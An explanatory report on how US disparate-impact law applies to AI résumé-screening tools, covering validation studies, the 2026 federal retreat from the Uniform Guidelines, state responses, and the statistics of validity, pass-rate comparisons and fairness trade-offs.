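In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* that employers only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and that the worker had to persuade the court it was inadequate. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in 1991, so the employer now loses if the evidence on job-relatedness is evenly balanced.

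### Three kinds of validation

The 1991 act doesn't define "job related". For decades, employers' main guide was the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure had an adverse impact on a group could either remove the impact or validate the procedure. Courts didn't have to follow the Guidelines but often relied on them.

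The Guidelines recognise three kinds of validation, and a résumé-scoring model would need a different study for each.

| Kind | What the study must show | What it would involve for the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores are related to important parts of job performance | Comparing people's scores with how well they later handle calls |
| Content | The procedure is a representative sample of the job | Showing that the software checks only for experience the job uses |
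| Construct | The procedure measures a trait that matters for the job | Showing that the score measures, say, patience, and that patient staff do better |

Criterion-related validation is the most natural choice for a scoring model. The company would first analyse the job and choose measures of performance, such as the share of calls resolved. It would then compare these measures with the scores of a reasonably large group of workers and report how strong the relationship is and whether it could be due to chance. Where feasible, it would also check that the scores are fair to different groups.

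The company has no performance data on the people it rejected. If it hired only applicants who scored above 70, it can compare a 75 with a 90 but not with a 40, and over such a narrow range a score that predicts performance well can look useless. Statisticians can correct for this, and the Guidelines require an employer to document the correction. The company could also score applicants for six months without showing recruiters the results, then compare the scores with how well the people it hired performed.

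Courts have rejected careless validation studies. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill hired a psychologist a few months before trial to validate its tests. He spent half a day at the plant and left its managers to run the study. They compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of workers, but nobody could tell what the supervisors had based the rankings on. The Supreme Court did not accept the result. A firm that validates a résumé model against its managers' annual ratings could have the same problem.

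Content validation suits work samples, such as a simulated phone call. A résumé isn't a sample of call-centre work, so the software would have to assess only specific training or experience identified in the job analysis, such as experience answering billing questions. A language model that gives each résumé an overall mark out of 100 would probably fail, because nobody could say which parts of the job the mark represents.

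Construct validation would be the hardest. A vendor that claimed to detect patience in résumés would have to show both that its score measures patience and that patience is linked to good work. The Guidelines call this effort "extensive and arduous".

An employer can't meet the Guidelines with a vendor's sales material, testimonials or reputation. It can rely on a good study done elsewhere if the jobs are substantially the same, so the call centre could not use a vendor's study of software engineers. The study would also have to cover the kind of output the employer uses. Evidence for a language model's numerical scores would be weak support for its pass/fail verdicts, which Roy and colleagues generally found to be worse.

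### How far an employer can go to remove a disparity

The call centre cannot legally remove its disparity by giving Black applicants a lower pass mark, although that would be the simplest way. In the 1980s, government job centres reported some test results as percentiles within each racial group, so Black and white applicants with the same raw mark received different scores. The 1991 act banned this practice. It forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

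An employer also takes a risk if it throws out everyone's results. In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams to decide which firefighters to promote. On the lieutenants' exam, the pass rate was 58 percent for white candidates (25 of 43), 32 percent for Black candidates (6 of 19) and 20 percent for Hispanic candidates (3 of 15). All the candidates who scored high enough for the eight vacancies were white. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well then sued the city.

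In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that the city had made a decision based on race, which it could do only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The disparity alone was not enough. Consultants had based the exams on a detailed analysis of the jobs, and nobody had shown that the city had refused an equally valid exam with a smaller disparity.

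The judges left employers more freedom before a test is given, when they may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone. The call centre could therefore compare three models before launch and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that predict equally well. Its legal position would be much weaker if it ranked this month's applicants, disliked the result and ran a different model on the same people.

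Retraining the model after a year of use seems closer to designing a test than to discarding its results, as long as the new version applies only to future applicants. Nobody has yet earned a place under that version. But *Ricci* concerned a single exam whose winners were known, and courts may treat continually updated software differently.

### The Justice Department's opinion

In 2024, the EEOC, the Justice Department and other agencies warned that automated systems could break existing discrimination law (Department of Justice, *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection*, 2024). The government's position has since changed. In February 2026, the EEOC's new chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional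 as the EEOC applied them.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded on 9 June that this liability is unconstitutional. OLC's main argument is that the law builds in the dilemma New Haven faced in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where the city risked a lawsuit whether it used or discarded the results of a promotion test. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits have to watch their racial statistics and may start making decisions to improve them. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and OLC reasons that the government can't pressure private firms into doing it either. OLC would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that probably hide intentional discrimination.

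OLC would change each step of the case:

| Step | Under the 1991 act | OLC's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The applicant proves that a particular practice caused it | The applicant must also allege facts showing the cause at the start of the lawsuit |
| Justification | The employer proves that the practice is job-related and necessary | Practices are presumptively job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones with no plausible link to the job are unlawful |
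| Alternative | The applicant proves that an equally effective alternative has a smaller disparity | The employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable |

OLC also considers the Guidelines far too demanding. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It argues that an employer that satisfies them has done much more than Title VII requires.

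Some of this is persuasive. New Haven faced a lawsuit whatever it did, and a small employer could hardly run a criterion-related study for a job it fills twice a year. But several items OLC quotes as examples of excessive detail are sensible. One is the correction for a narrow range of scores, without which the call centre might reject a good tool or keep a bad one.

### Would Duke Power win today?

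OLC's argument is weakest on the second step. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and defines this word as carrying the burden of persuasion. A presumption in the employer's favour shifts most of that burden back to the worker, which Congress rejected in 1991. OLC answers that a stricter reading would push employers towards quotas and so make the statute unconstitutional. Its more flexible standard relies heavily on *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court housing case decided under a different statute.

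OLC's examples of presumptively job-related requirements include aptitude tests and high school graduation, the two requirements that Duke Power lost over. OLC replies that there was at least a serious risk that the company had discriminated on purpose, given its segregated jobs and the timing of the tests. Duke Power might therefore still lose on an inference of intent. But the Supreme Court accepted the finding that the company had no such intent and ruled against it anyway.

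The presumption also fits software badly. An employer that asks for a diploma can say why, and a judge can decide whether the reason is plausible, but nobody chooses the individual patterns in a model trained on thousands of résumés. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC before Lucas, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. She thinks the test for any screening device should remain whether it measures what the job requires.

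The call centre's software might mark down applicants from certain neighbourhoods because of an accident in its training data, without anyone intending it. On OLC's theory, the company would hardly ever be liable, because the doctrine's purpose would be to detect intent. On the theory in *Griggs*, this is a typical disparate-impact case. The disagreement is mostly about whether the law should cover unintended barriers.

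OLC's reasoning could even make it risky to remove such a barrier, because it treats neutral-looking changes as intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter the racial balance. A white applicant could therefore argue that the call centre discriminated by choosing the model with the smallest disparity, even though it chose the model before anyone applied. The Court did not go that far in *Ricci*, and the argument is strange when the alternative predicts equally well, since the statute makes an employer liable for refusing such an alternative.

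### The EEOC withdraws the Guidelines

Federal agencies acted on the opinion quickly. The EEOC rescinded its separate guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, effective 6 July. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) notes that employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defense. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal government, announced that it had removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations, citing the OLC opinion.

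The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the Uniform Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) confirms that the commission approved a final rule.

The same day, again by 2–1, the commission stopped requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), Lucas said that companies had misused the data to favour some groups, and that the EEOC can still subpoena the figures when it investigates. In the same article, Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the dissenting vote, said that erasing data won't erase discrimination and will make it harder to prove.

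Kotagal's objection matters more if courts also accept OLC's first change, because an applicant would then need facts about a tool's effects before her lawsuit could get under way, and she usually has no way to get them. The workforce reports would not have supplied all these facts, because they covered employees and not applicants, but they helped investigators decide where to look.

Workers can still sue under Title VII. Christopher Patrick, a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, called the opinion a significant shift in the government's position but not a change in the statute. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, from the law firm Constangy, advises employers to keep monitoring for disparities because plaintiffs' lawyers routinely use statistics to challenge hiring decisions, including those that involve algorithms.

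An employer that stopped validating its tools now would be relying on judges to adopt OLC's reading before anyone sues it. If they don't, it will have to prove job-relatedness without an existing study, and one done in a hurry may be rejected, as Albemarle's was. OLC's opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination, so an employer can't rely on it against a claim like the one older applicants brought against Workday.

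### The states' response

On 16 September 2026, attorneys general published joint guidance stating that disparate-impact protections remain legal and enforceable. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, lists 14 states, including California, Illinois and New York. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes the guidance as a reminder to residents and businesses that their rights have survived "federal attacks".

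The attorneys general argue that presidents and agencies can't rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that disparate-impact law covers hidden or unintentional bias that a ban on deliberate discrimination would miss. They describe it as a ban on *unjustified* barriers where a less harmful option is available. This partly addresses OLC's complaint about quotas, since an employer that can justify its tool may keep it despite the disparity. It doesn't fully address OLC's concern that an employer may prefer to fix its numbers quietly rather than pay for a study and a trial.

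States have also been changing their own laws. Illinois added disparate impact to its Human Rights Act on 31 July, effective 1 January 2027, and Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* (2026) reports that New Jersey and New York adopted bans on disparate impact in late 2025. New Jersey's rules cover automated tools and hold employers responsible for tools they buy, according to DCI Consulting's *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (2026). DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* counts four states that have recently codified disparate impact, adopted the Uniform Guidelines or both.

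Texas, by contrast, bans using AI with the intent to discriminate, and The National Law Review quotes a provision of its law that a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. If the call-centre company used the same software in Newark and Houston, New Jersey could require it to justify the disparity, while Texas would need evidence that the company intended to discriminate. A worker in Houston could still bring a federal claim.

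These state laws would be vulnerable if the Supreme Court adopted OLC's constitutional argument, because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also binds the states. OLC's advice to a federal agency doesn't itself bind state judges.

The doctrine is much less useful to rejected students than to rejected job applicants. Universities that receive federal money are covered by Title VI of the same act, not by Title VII, which covers employment. The Supreme Court has held that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. Some federal agencies had also banned unjustified disparities by regulation, but the Justice Department rescinded its ban in December 2025. A student rejected by a formula that excludes one racial group at a higher rate would therefore be unlikely to win under federal law without evidence of intent.

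### Testing as evidence in California

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, issued regulations on automated systems that took effect on 1 October 2025. Under these regulations, both anti-bias testing and the lack of it are relevant evidence in a discrimination case. The regulations don't require employers to test, and testing doesn't automatically protect them from liability.

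A judge can consider the quality, scope and date of the testing, its results and the employer's response. Suppose the call centre tested its software in 2025 and discovered the disparity. If the company then found that the software was penalising a phrase unrelated to the work and removed the penalty, the test would help its defence. If it kept using the software unchanged, a worker's lawyer would probably use the test report as evidence against it.

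Some employers are reluctant to test at all because the results could be used against them. In California, a worker can also use the absence of a test against them. Employers are better protected against OLC's objection if they act on what the test shows about job performance. A phrase that doesn't predict performance is worth removing whatever its effect on any group, and the company should record that reason.

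California's employment regulations also adopt the 1978 Uniform Guidelines as state rules. The EEOC's vote should not change this, so an employer there still has good reason to do the validation study that the federal government no longer recommends.

### California's exception for hiring and admissions

California's rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) let a business make "admission, acceptance, or hiring decisions" without offering an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess someone's ability to perform, and the tool works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

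An earlier draft would have required the business to evaluate the tool for accuracy and discrimination, and to adopt policies and training to keep it working properly. The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped both requirements in 2025, when it revised the rules to make them less costly for businesses. The final condition depends on what the tool does, so a firm could meet it by luck without testing anything, or fail it despite being careful if the tool turned out not to work. In practice, though, a firm that had tested nothing would have no way to answer the regulator's questions.

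A business may rely on the exception only if it uses the tool solely to assess ability, so a tool that "works for the business's purpose" has to work for assessing ability. Cutting 2,400 applications to 50 isn't enough, because a lottery could do that without assessing anyone's ability. The most natural evidence would therefore be much like a criterion-related validation study.

Suppose a for-profit coding school scores its applicants with software but hides the scores from its staff for one intake and admits 200 students as usual. If 80 of the 100 highest-scoring students complete the course and only 55 of the 100 lowest-scoring do, the school has decent evidence that the software measures ability to perform in its programme. If the figures are 68 and 67, the scores barely predict completion, and the school should offer the opt-out.

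Some tools would fail the "solely" test even if they predicted well. Examples are software that predicts how soon someone will leave and a match score that also reflects how likely someone is to reply to a recruiter, the kind of mixture Zhao and Wei warned about. An employer that used either would probably have to offer an opt-out or an appeal.

Whether a tool "unlawfully" discriminates depends on discrimination law, which in California includes disparate impact. A business therefore can't meet this condition just by showing that it left race and sex out of the data. It would need to compare pass rates between groups and, if they differed markedly, be ready to justify the tool and explain why it had not adopted a less discriminatory alternative. A business that wants to avoid offering an opt-out needs roughly the same evidence as an employer defending a lawsuit, and needs it before anybody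 sues.

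## What can statistics show about a model's accuracy and fairness?

The call-centre company that has to justify its résumé software needs one number for how well the scores predict performance and others for how the results differ between groups. These are fairly simple to calculate, but the company has no performance data for the applicants it rejected.

### What a validity figure means

Psychologists usually measure validity as the correlation between people's scores and their later performance. A correlation of 0 means high scorers perform no better on average than low scorers, and 1 means performance rises exactly in line with the score. Even good selection methods seldom have a validity much above 0.4.

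Suppose the software's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, and both follow a bell curve. If the company hires the top-scoring tenth of applicants, its average hire will perform about as well as an applicant at the 70th percentile, compared with the 50th if it hired at random. But if the company compares two random applicants, the one with the higher score will be the better worker only about 60 percent of the time. The software could therefore save the company a lot of money while still ranking many applicants wrongly.

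The company's own estimate will also be uncertain. If it finds a correlation of 0.3 in a study of 100 workers, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Correcting for a narrow range of scores

If the company hired only high scorers, the correlation among its workers understates how well the score would sort all its applicants. Statisticians call this range restriction, and the standard correction is:

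corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the workers. U is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the applicants' scores divided by that of the workers' scores.

Suppose the call centre hired the half of its applicants with the highest scores. The standard deviation of the scores is 15 points among all applicants and 9 among the workers hired, so U, the ratio of the two, is 1.67. If the correlation among the workers is 0.20, the corrected correlation is 0.32.

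Suppose instead that the company had chosen its workers by interview and scored their résumés only afterwards. The interviews would hardly have narrowed the range of software scores, so the standard deviation might have fallen only from 15 to 14. Correcting the same correlation of 0.20 would then raise it only to 0.21. An analyst who guessed at the spread of applicants' scores without records of them could report 0.32 when the right answer was 0.21.

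### The 2022 re-analysis

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that researchers had been making roughly this mistake for decades. Most prominently, they lowered the validity estimate for tests of general cognitive ability, which a widely used 1998 summary had put at 0.51.

That figure began as an average correlation of 0.28 between test scores and supervisors' ratings. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which lowers the correlation, so the researchers divided it by the square root of the ratings' reliability (0.60) and got 0.36. They then corrected for range restriction (workers' scores varying less than applicants' scores) and got 0.51. But the employers in these studies had not used the test to choose their staff. Sackett and colleagues calculated that such a large correction would make sense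 only if the employers' actual hiring methods correlated at least 0.80 with the test, which they considered implausible. They dropped the correction, added other studies and arrived at 0.31.

| Selection method | 1998 summary | 2022 re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (standard questions and scoring) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Assessment centre (a series of simulated work exercises) | 0.37 | 0.29 |
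| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Not everyone accepts the new figures. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the advice against correcting studies of existing employees. An employer can avoid most of this argument by keeping every applicant's scores, so that it can calculate U instead of assuming it.

An average can also hide a lot of variation. Two reviews of integrity tests, which try to predict dishonesty at work, each covered about 7,000 people. Sackett and colleagues estimated the tests' validity at 0.44 from one review and 0.18 from the other, and researchers who tried to explain the discrepancy couldn't. Sackett and colleagues' follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, urges employers to consider both the average validity and how much it varies between studies.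 A vendor that quotes the average of 0.42 for structured interviews therefore hasn't shown how well its own interview works.

### When the outcome is missing altogether

Range restriction corrections don't help much if the company wants to compare its software with a new model that would have chosen different people. Suppose the new model recommends 100 past applicants, and the company hired 40 of them, 30 of whom did well. The observed success rate is 75 percent, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30 percent, if the other 60 would all have failed, to 90 percent, if they would all have done well.

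A company doesn't observe how the applicants it didn't hire would have performed, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Zhao and Wei warn against treating these missing outcomes as failures. A model trained that way would learn to repeat the company's past rejections.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tried three ways around the problem. They compared a Fortune 500 company's recruiters with résumé-screening algorithms in choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The outcome was whether an applicant, if interviewed, would get a job offer and accept it.

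The researchers first checked whether, among applicants the company had interviewed, those with high algorithm scores had been hired more often. This requires few assumptions, but covers only applicants the recruiters chose to interview. They then gave extra weight to interviewed applicants from groups that the recruiters seldom chose. If recruiters interview one in ten applicants with a certain background, each one interviewed counts as ten. This works only if the recruiters weren't acting on useful information that is missing from the data. That is plausible here because they had little more than the résumé.

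Li and colleagues could check that assumption because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were stricter than others. If screeners could spot talent that the data missed, the applicants chosen by strict screeners should have done better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, but they did no better.

The algorithms did better under all three methods. With the weighting, 32 percent of the applicants chosen by a conventional algorithm would have been hired, compared with 10 percent of those chosen by recruiters. But the outcome measured was the company's own hiring decision, and job performance ratings were available for only a small subset of workers. An employer that can wait would get better evidence by hiding the scores from recruiters for a while, as the call centre could.

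### How well machine learning predicts performance

Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, reviewed nearly 20 studies published since 2016 and concluded that machine-learning scores predict job performance about as well as mental ability tests, for which the review gives a correlation of about 0.20 before corrections and 0.40 after. Sackett and colleagues' criticism applies to the 0.40 figure. Correcting 0.20 only for unreliability in supervisors' ratings gives about 0.26.

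One of the better examples is a set of automated video interviews designed to work across jobs and employers. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* reports an uncorrected correlation of 0.24 between scores and performance in five organisations, and small differences between groups. When people took the assessment twice, their two scores correlated at 0.72. This is respectable, but similar to the results of older methods, which cost much more per applicant.

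A model can learn prejudices from the human ratings it trains on, so Campion is too generous in also arguing that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias". In much of the early research, software agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. As with GRADE, the PhD admissions model in Texas, this agreement doesn't show that the raters were right.

### How well language models judge applicants

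Researchers know less about language models. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a test with known right answers. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they had a model write a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They then made a weaker version by removing some required qualifications and a stronger version by adding some preferred ones, and asked nine models to choose between résumés of different strength.

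In pairs where one candidate had everything the other had and more, Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, picked the better résumé 96 percent of the time. Many of the other models scored below 95 percent, although random guessing would get half right. When two résumés were equally good, the models often picked one when they should have declared a tie. Larger and newer models did better, so today's models would probably make fewer mistakes. But real applicants rarely differ so neatly. One might have more experience and the other a better degree, and the test can't show whether a model weighs these correctly.

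A model can also choose well on average and still change its decisions when only a résumé's presentation changes. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested models for this instability. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, ranked candidates best, putting them in the right order 78 percent of the time, but models that ranked candidates better were not necessarily more stable.

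Numerical scores from language models may be less precise than they look. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) had nine leading models rate answers to interview questions on a five-point scale. The 4,600 ratings were spread so unevenly that the scale worked as if it had about two points, and repeated ratings of the same answer were unreliable. An employer that ranked hundreds of applicants by such scores would get large groups of tied applicants and would separate many of the rest by chance.

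Two field experiments are more encouraging, although neither tests whether a language model's score predicts performance at work. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, randomly assigned job candidates to recruiters who saw either a résumé and its score, or those plus a report from an AI-led interview. Each shortlisted candidate then had a final interview with a hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had chosen them. The pass rate was 46 percent for candidates shortlisted with the report and 29 percent for the others. The samples were small, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Two of the four authors have ties to micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer, and candidates who pass an interview may not do the job well.

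*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also measured workers' productivity. In an experiment with 70,000 applicants, those interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12 percent more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a human, and the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Zhao and Wei point out that productivity records covered only some of the hires. Human recruiters also evaluated every interview, so the experiment supports using AI to ask the questions but doesn't show that it can evaluate the answers.

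### Comparing pass rates

Under the four-fifths rule, which California still uses, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The impact ratio is one group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group.

A significance test answers a different question, which is how often a difference this large would arise by chance if the tool passed both groups at the same underlying rate. The usual test divides the difference in pass rates by its standard error:

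z = (a − b) / √(p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n))

Here a and b are the two pass rates, m and n are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall pass rate. By convention, a z above about 2 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time.

Suppose 180 of 600 men and 84 of 400 women pass a test. The pass rates are 30 percent for men and 21 percent for women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70. The overall pass rate is 26.4 percent, which gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points for the difference between the two rates. Dividing the 9-point difference by 2.8 gives a z of about 3.2. The table compares this employer with a smaller and a larger one, and its last column gives the range of true ratios reasonably consistent with the data.

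| Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio | Below 0.8? | z | Significant? | Plausible range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 of 600 | 84 of 400 | 0.70 | Yes | 3.2 | Yes | 0.56 to 0.88 |
| 18 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 0.67 | Yes | 1.1 | No | 0.32 to 1.38 |
| 1,800 of 6,000 | 1,080 of 4,000 | 0.90 | No | 3.2 | Yes | 0.84 to 0.96 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but its ratio would have been 0.83 if two more women had got through. Its data fit both a tool that strongly favours men and one that favours women. The large employer passes the rule, although its disparity is almost certainly real. If women had got through at the same rate as men, 120 more of them would have done so.

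The 1978 Guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule make an exception for small numbers. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) notes that courts prefer significance tests, and that the rule exposes small firms to more liability than large ones. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticizes computer scientists for treating the rule as law, and argues that it is not an appropriate statistical test.

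Significance tests have the opposite weakness. Even a trivial difference is significant if there are enough applicants, and a serious one may not be if there are few. Suppose a tool's true pass rates are 30 percent for men and 24 percent for women, a ratio of 0.8. An employer would need roughly 850 applicants of each sex to have an 80 percent chance of getting a significant result. Small employers will therefore usually get no significant result, even if their tool has a problem. The range in the last column of the table is more useful than either test alone, because it shows both the size of the disparity and the uncertainty.

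An employer that runs many tests will also get false alarms. Thirty-four tests at the usual significance threshold would produce one or two significant results by chance. *AgentFairBench* (2026) made 34 comparisons of how language models treated identical profiles with different names, and only one had a ratio of selection rates below 0.8. In that case, a Claude Sonnet model selected 50 percent of the profiles with names typical of white men and 64.6 percent of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.77. This disparity remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, but it came from only 24 invented profiles. But an employer that pools all its jobs to avoid false alarms can miss real disparities, as the pymetrics records showed.

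The ratio of pass rates can also look reassuring when a tool passes nearly everyone. If 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women pass, the ratio is 0.92, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

### Why a score can't be fair in every sense

Pass rates don't take into account who would have done the job well. An employer that knows this can compare how often the tool is right about each group, but there are several ways to do so:

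- Precision is the share of the people it passes who would succeed.
- The true-positive rate is the share of people who would succeed that it passes.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people who would fail that it passes.

In general, all three cannot be equal for men and women if the two groups succeed at different rates, though it would be reasonable to want them to be.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job. In group A, 50 percent would succeed in the job, and in group B, 30 percent would. For both groups, the tool has a precision of 0.8 and a true-positive rate of 0.6.

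| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 500 | 300 |
| Would succeed, and pass (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone who passes (so that 80% succeed) | 375 | 225 |
| Would fail, but pass | 75 | 45 |
| Would fail | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 6.4% |

Among applicants who would fail, those from group A are more than twice as likely to get through as those from group B. This difference follows from the first three rows, so nobody has to program the software to produce it.

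The proof repeats the same steps with letters. Call the success rate s, the precision v, the true-positive rate t and the false-positive rate f. Out of N people in a group, sN would succeed and tsN of them pass. Those are a share v of everyone who passes, so tsN/v people pass in total and tsN(1 − v)/v of them would fail. Dividing by the (1 − s)N people who would fail gives:

f = t × s/(1 − s) × (1 − v)/v

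When t and v are the same for both groups, f can be the same only if s is too, with two exceptions. One is a tool that never passes anyone who would fail, so v is 1 and f is 0. The other is a useless tool that passes nobody who would succeed.

Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of this result in 2016, during a dispute over software that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that same year. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 succeed, whichever group they belong to. Unless the groups have equal success rates or prediction is perfect, a calibrated score cannot give every group both the same average score among people who would succeed and the same average score among people who would fail.

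The proof for scores is just as short. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its success rate s. Let y be the average score of the people who would succeed and x that of the people who would fail. Then sy + (1 − s)x = s, so x = (1 − y) × s/(1 − s). Two groups with different success rates can share x and y only if prediction is perfect, with y = 1 and x = 0. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) uses this relationship to simplify Kleinberg and colleagues' proof, and *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) derives both results from one theorem.

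*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people in two groups, A and B, with success rates of 50 and 30 percent, and the gap in error rates between the groups remained at every shared cut-off. A separate cut-off for each group can equalise the error rates, but American employers can't legally use different cut-offs by race or sex. Equal error rates would also make precision unequal. A tool with a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.15 for both groups would have a precision of 80 percent for group A and 63 percent for group B.

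An employer therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most for its purpose. For a résumé screen, an equal true-positive rate seems the best choice, because an applicant who passes by mistake still has to get through an interview, while a good applicant who fails usually has no second chance. The tool in the example finds able applicants at the same rate in both groups, but it still fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. It passes 37.5 percent of group A and 22.5 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.60.

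The theorem takes the success rates as given, but an employer should be suspicious of them because they usually come from supervisors' ratings of people the employer chose to hire. If supervisors underrate women, women will appear to succeed less often, and the employer might conclude that unequal results are mathematically inevitable when the ratings are the cause.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

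Even if some disparity is unavoidable, an employer's model usually has more than necessary. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that with some effort a developer can almost certainly find an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. Unless a model is already as accurate as the data allow, other models exist that make different predictions with similar overall accuracy. It would be a coincidence if the first one the developer trained had the smallest disparity.

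To search for a less discriminatory model, a developer sets a minimum accuracy and retrains the model many times, each time changing something such as the random starting point, the training sample or the list of features. Of the models that are accurate enough, the developer keeps the one with the smallest gap in pass rates. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends searching across different families of models as well as within one.

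Critics have objected that a search for less discriminatory models could go on indefinitely. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for stopping. The developer decides in advance what it costs to train another model and how much a smaller disparity is worth. After training each model, the developer calculates an upper limit on the improvement to expect from one more, and stops when that is no longer worth the cost. The developer could show a court this calculation as evidence of a reasonable search. On public credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent, and sometimes fewer than ten models were enough.

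This calculation covers only the training process the developer chose. It can't rule out that a different design would do much better. The study of the Fortune 500 company suggests that design can matter a lot. The conventional algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. Another algorithm raised the scores of applicants whose prospects were uncertain, often because the company had interviewed few people like them, and learned from the results.

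| Who chooses | Share of interviewees who are Black or Hispanic | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with the bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

A company that used the conventional algorithm could argue that the algorithm with the bonus is not an equally effective alternative, because 27 percent is worse than 32. A company that still relied on its recruiters could not argue this, since the algorithm with the bonus did better than they did on both measures.

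### Why the improvement may not last

A developer that picks the best of many models will usually pick one whose test result was partly luck. Suppose it trains 60 models whose true gaps in pass rates average 6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Because the test data cover a limited number of people, each measured gap also has a random error with the same standard deviation. On average, the smallest measured gap will be about 2.7 points, but that model's true gap will be about 4.4. Half of its apparent improvement over the average model will disappear when the employer starts using it. If all 60 models had the same true gap, the whole improvement would disappear.

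To avoid this, the developer can set aside some applicants' data, use none of it to train or choose a model, and test the chosen model on it once. If the developer dislikes the result and tries another model, it has used the data for choosing and needs a new set. Each set must be large, since measuring a gap between groups to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 4,000 applicants from each group when about 30 percent of applicants pass.

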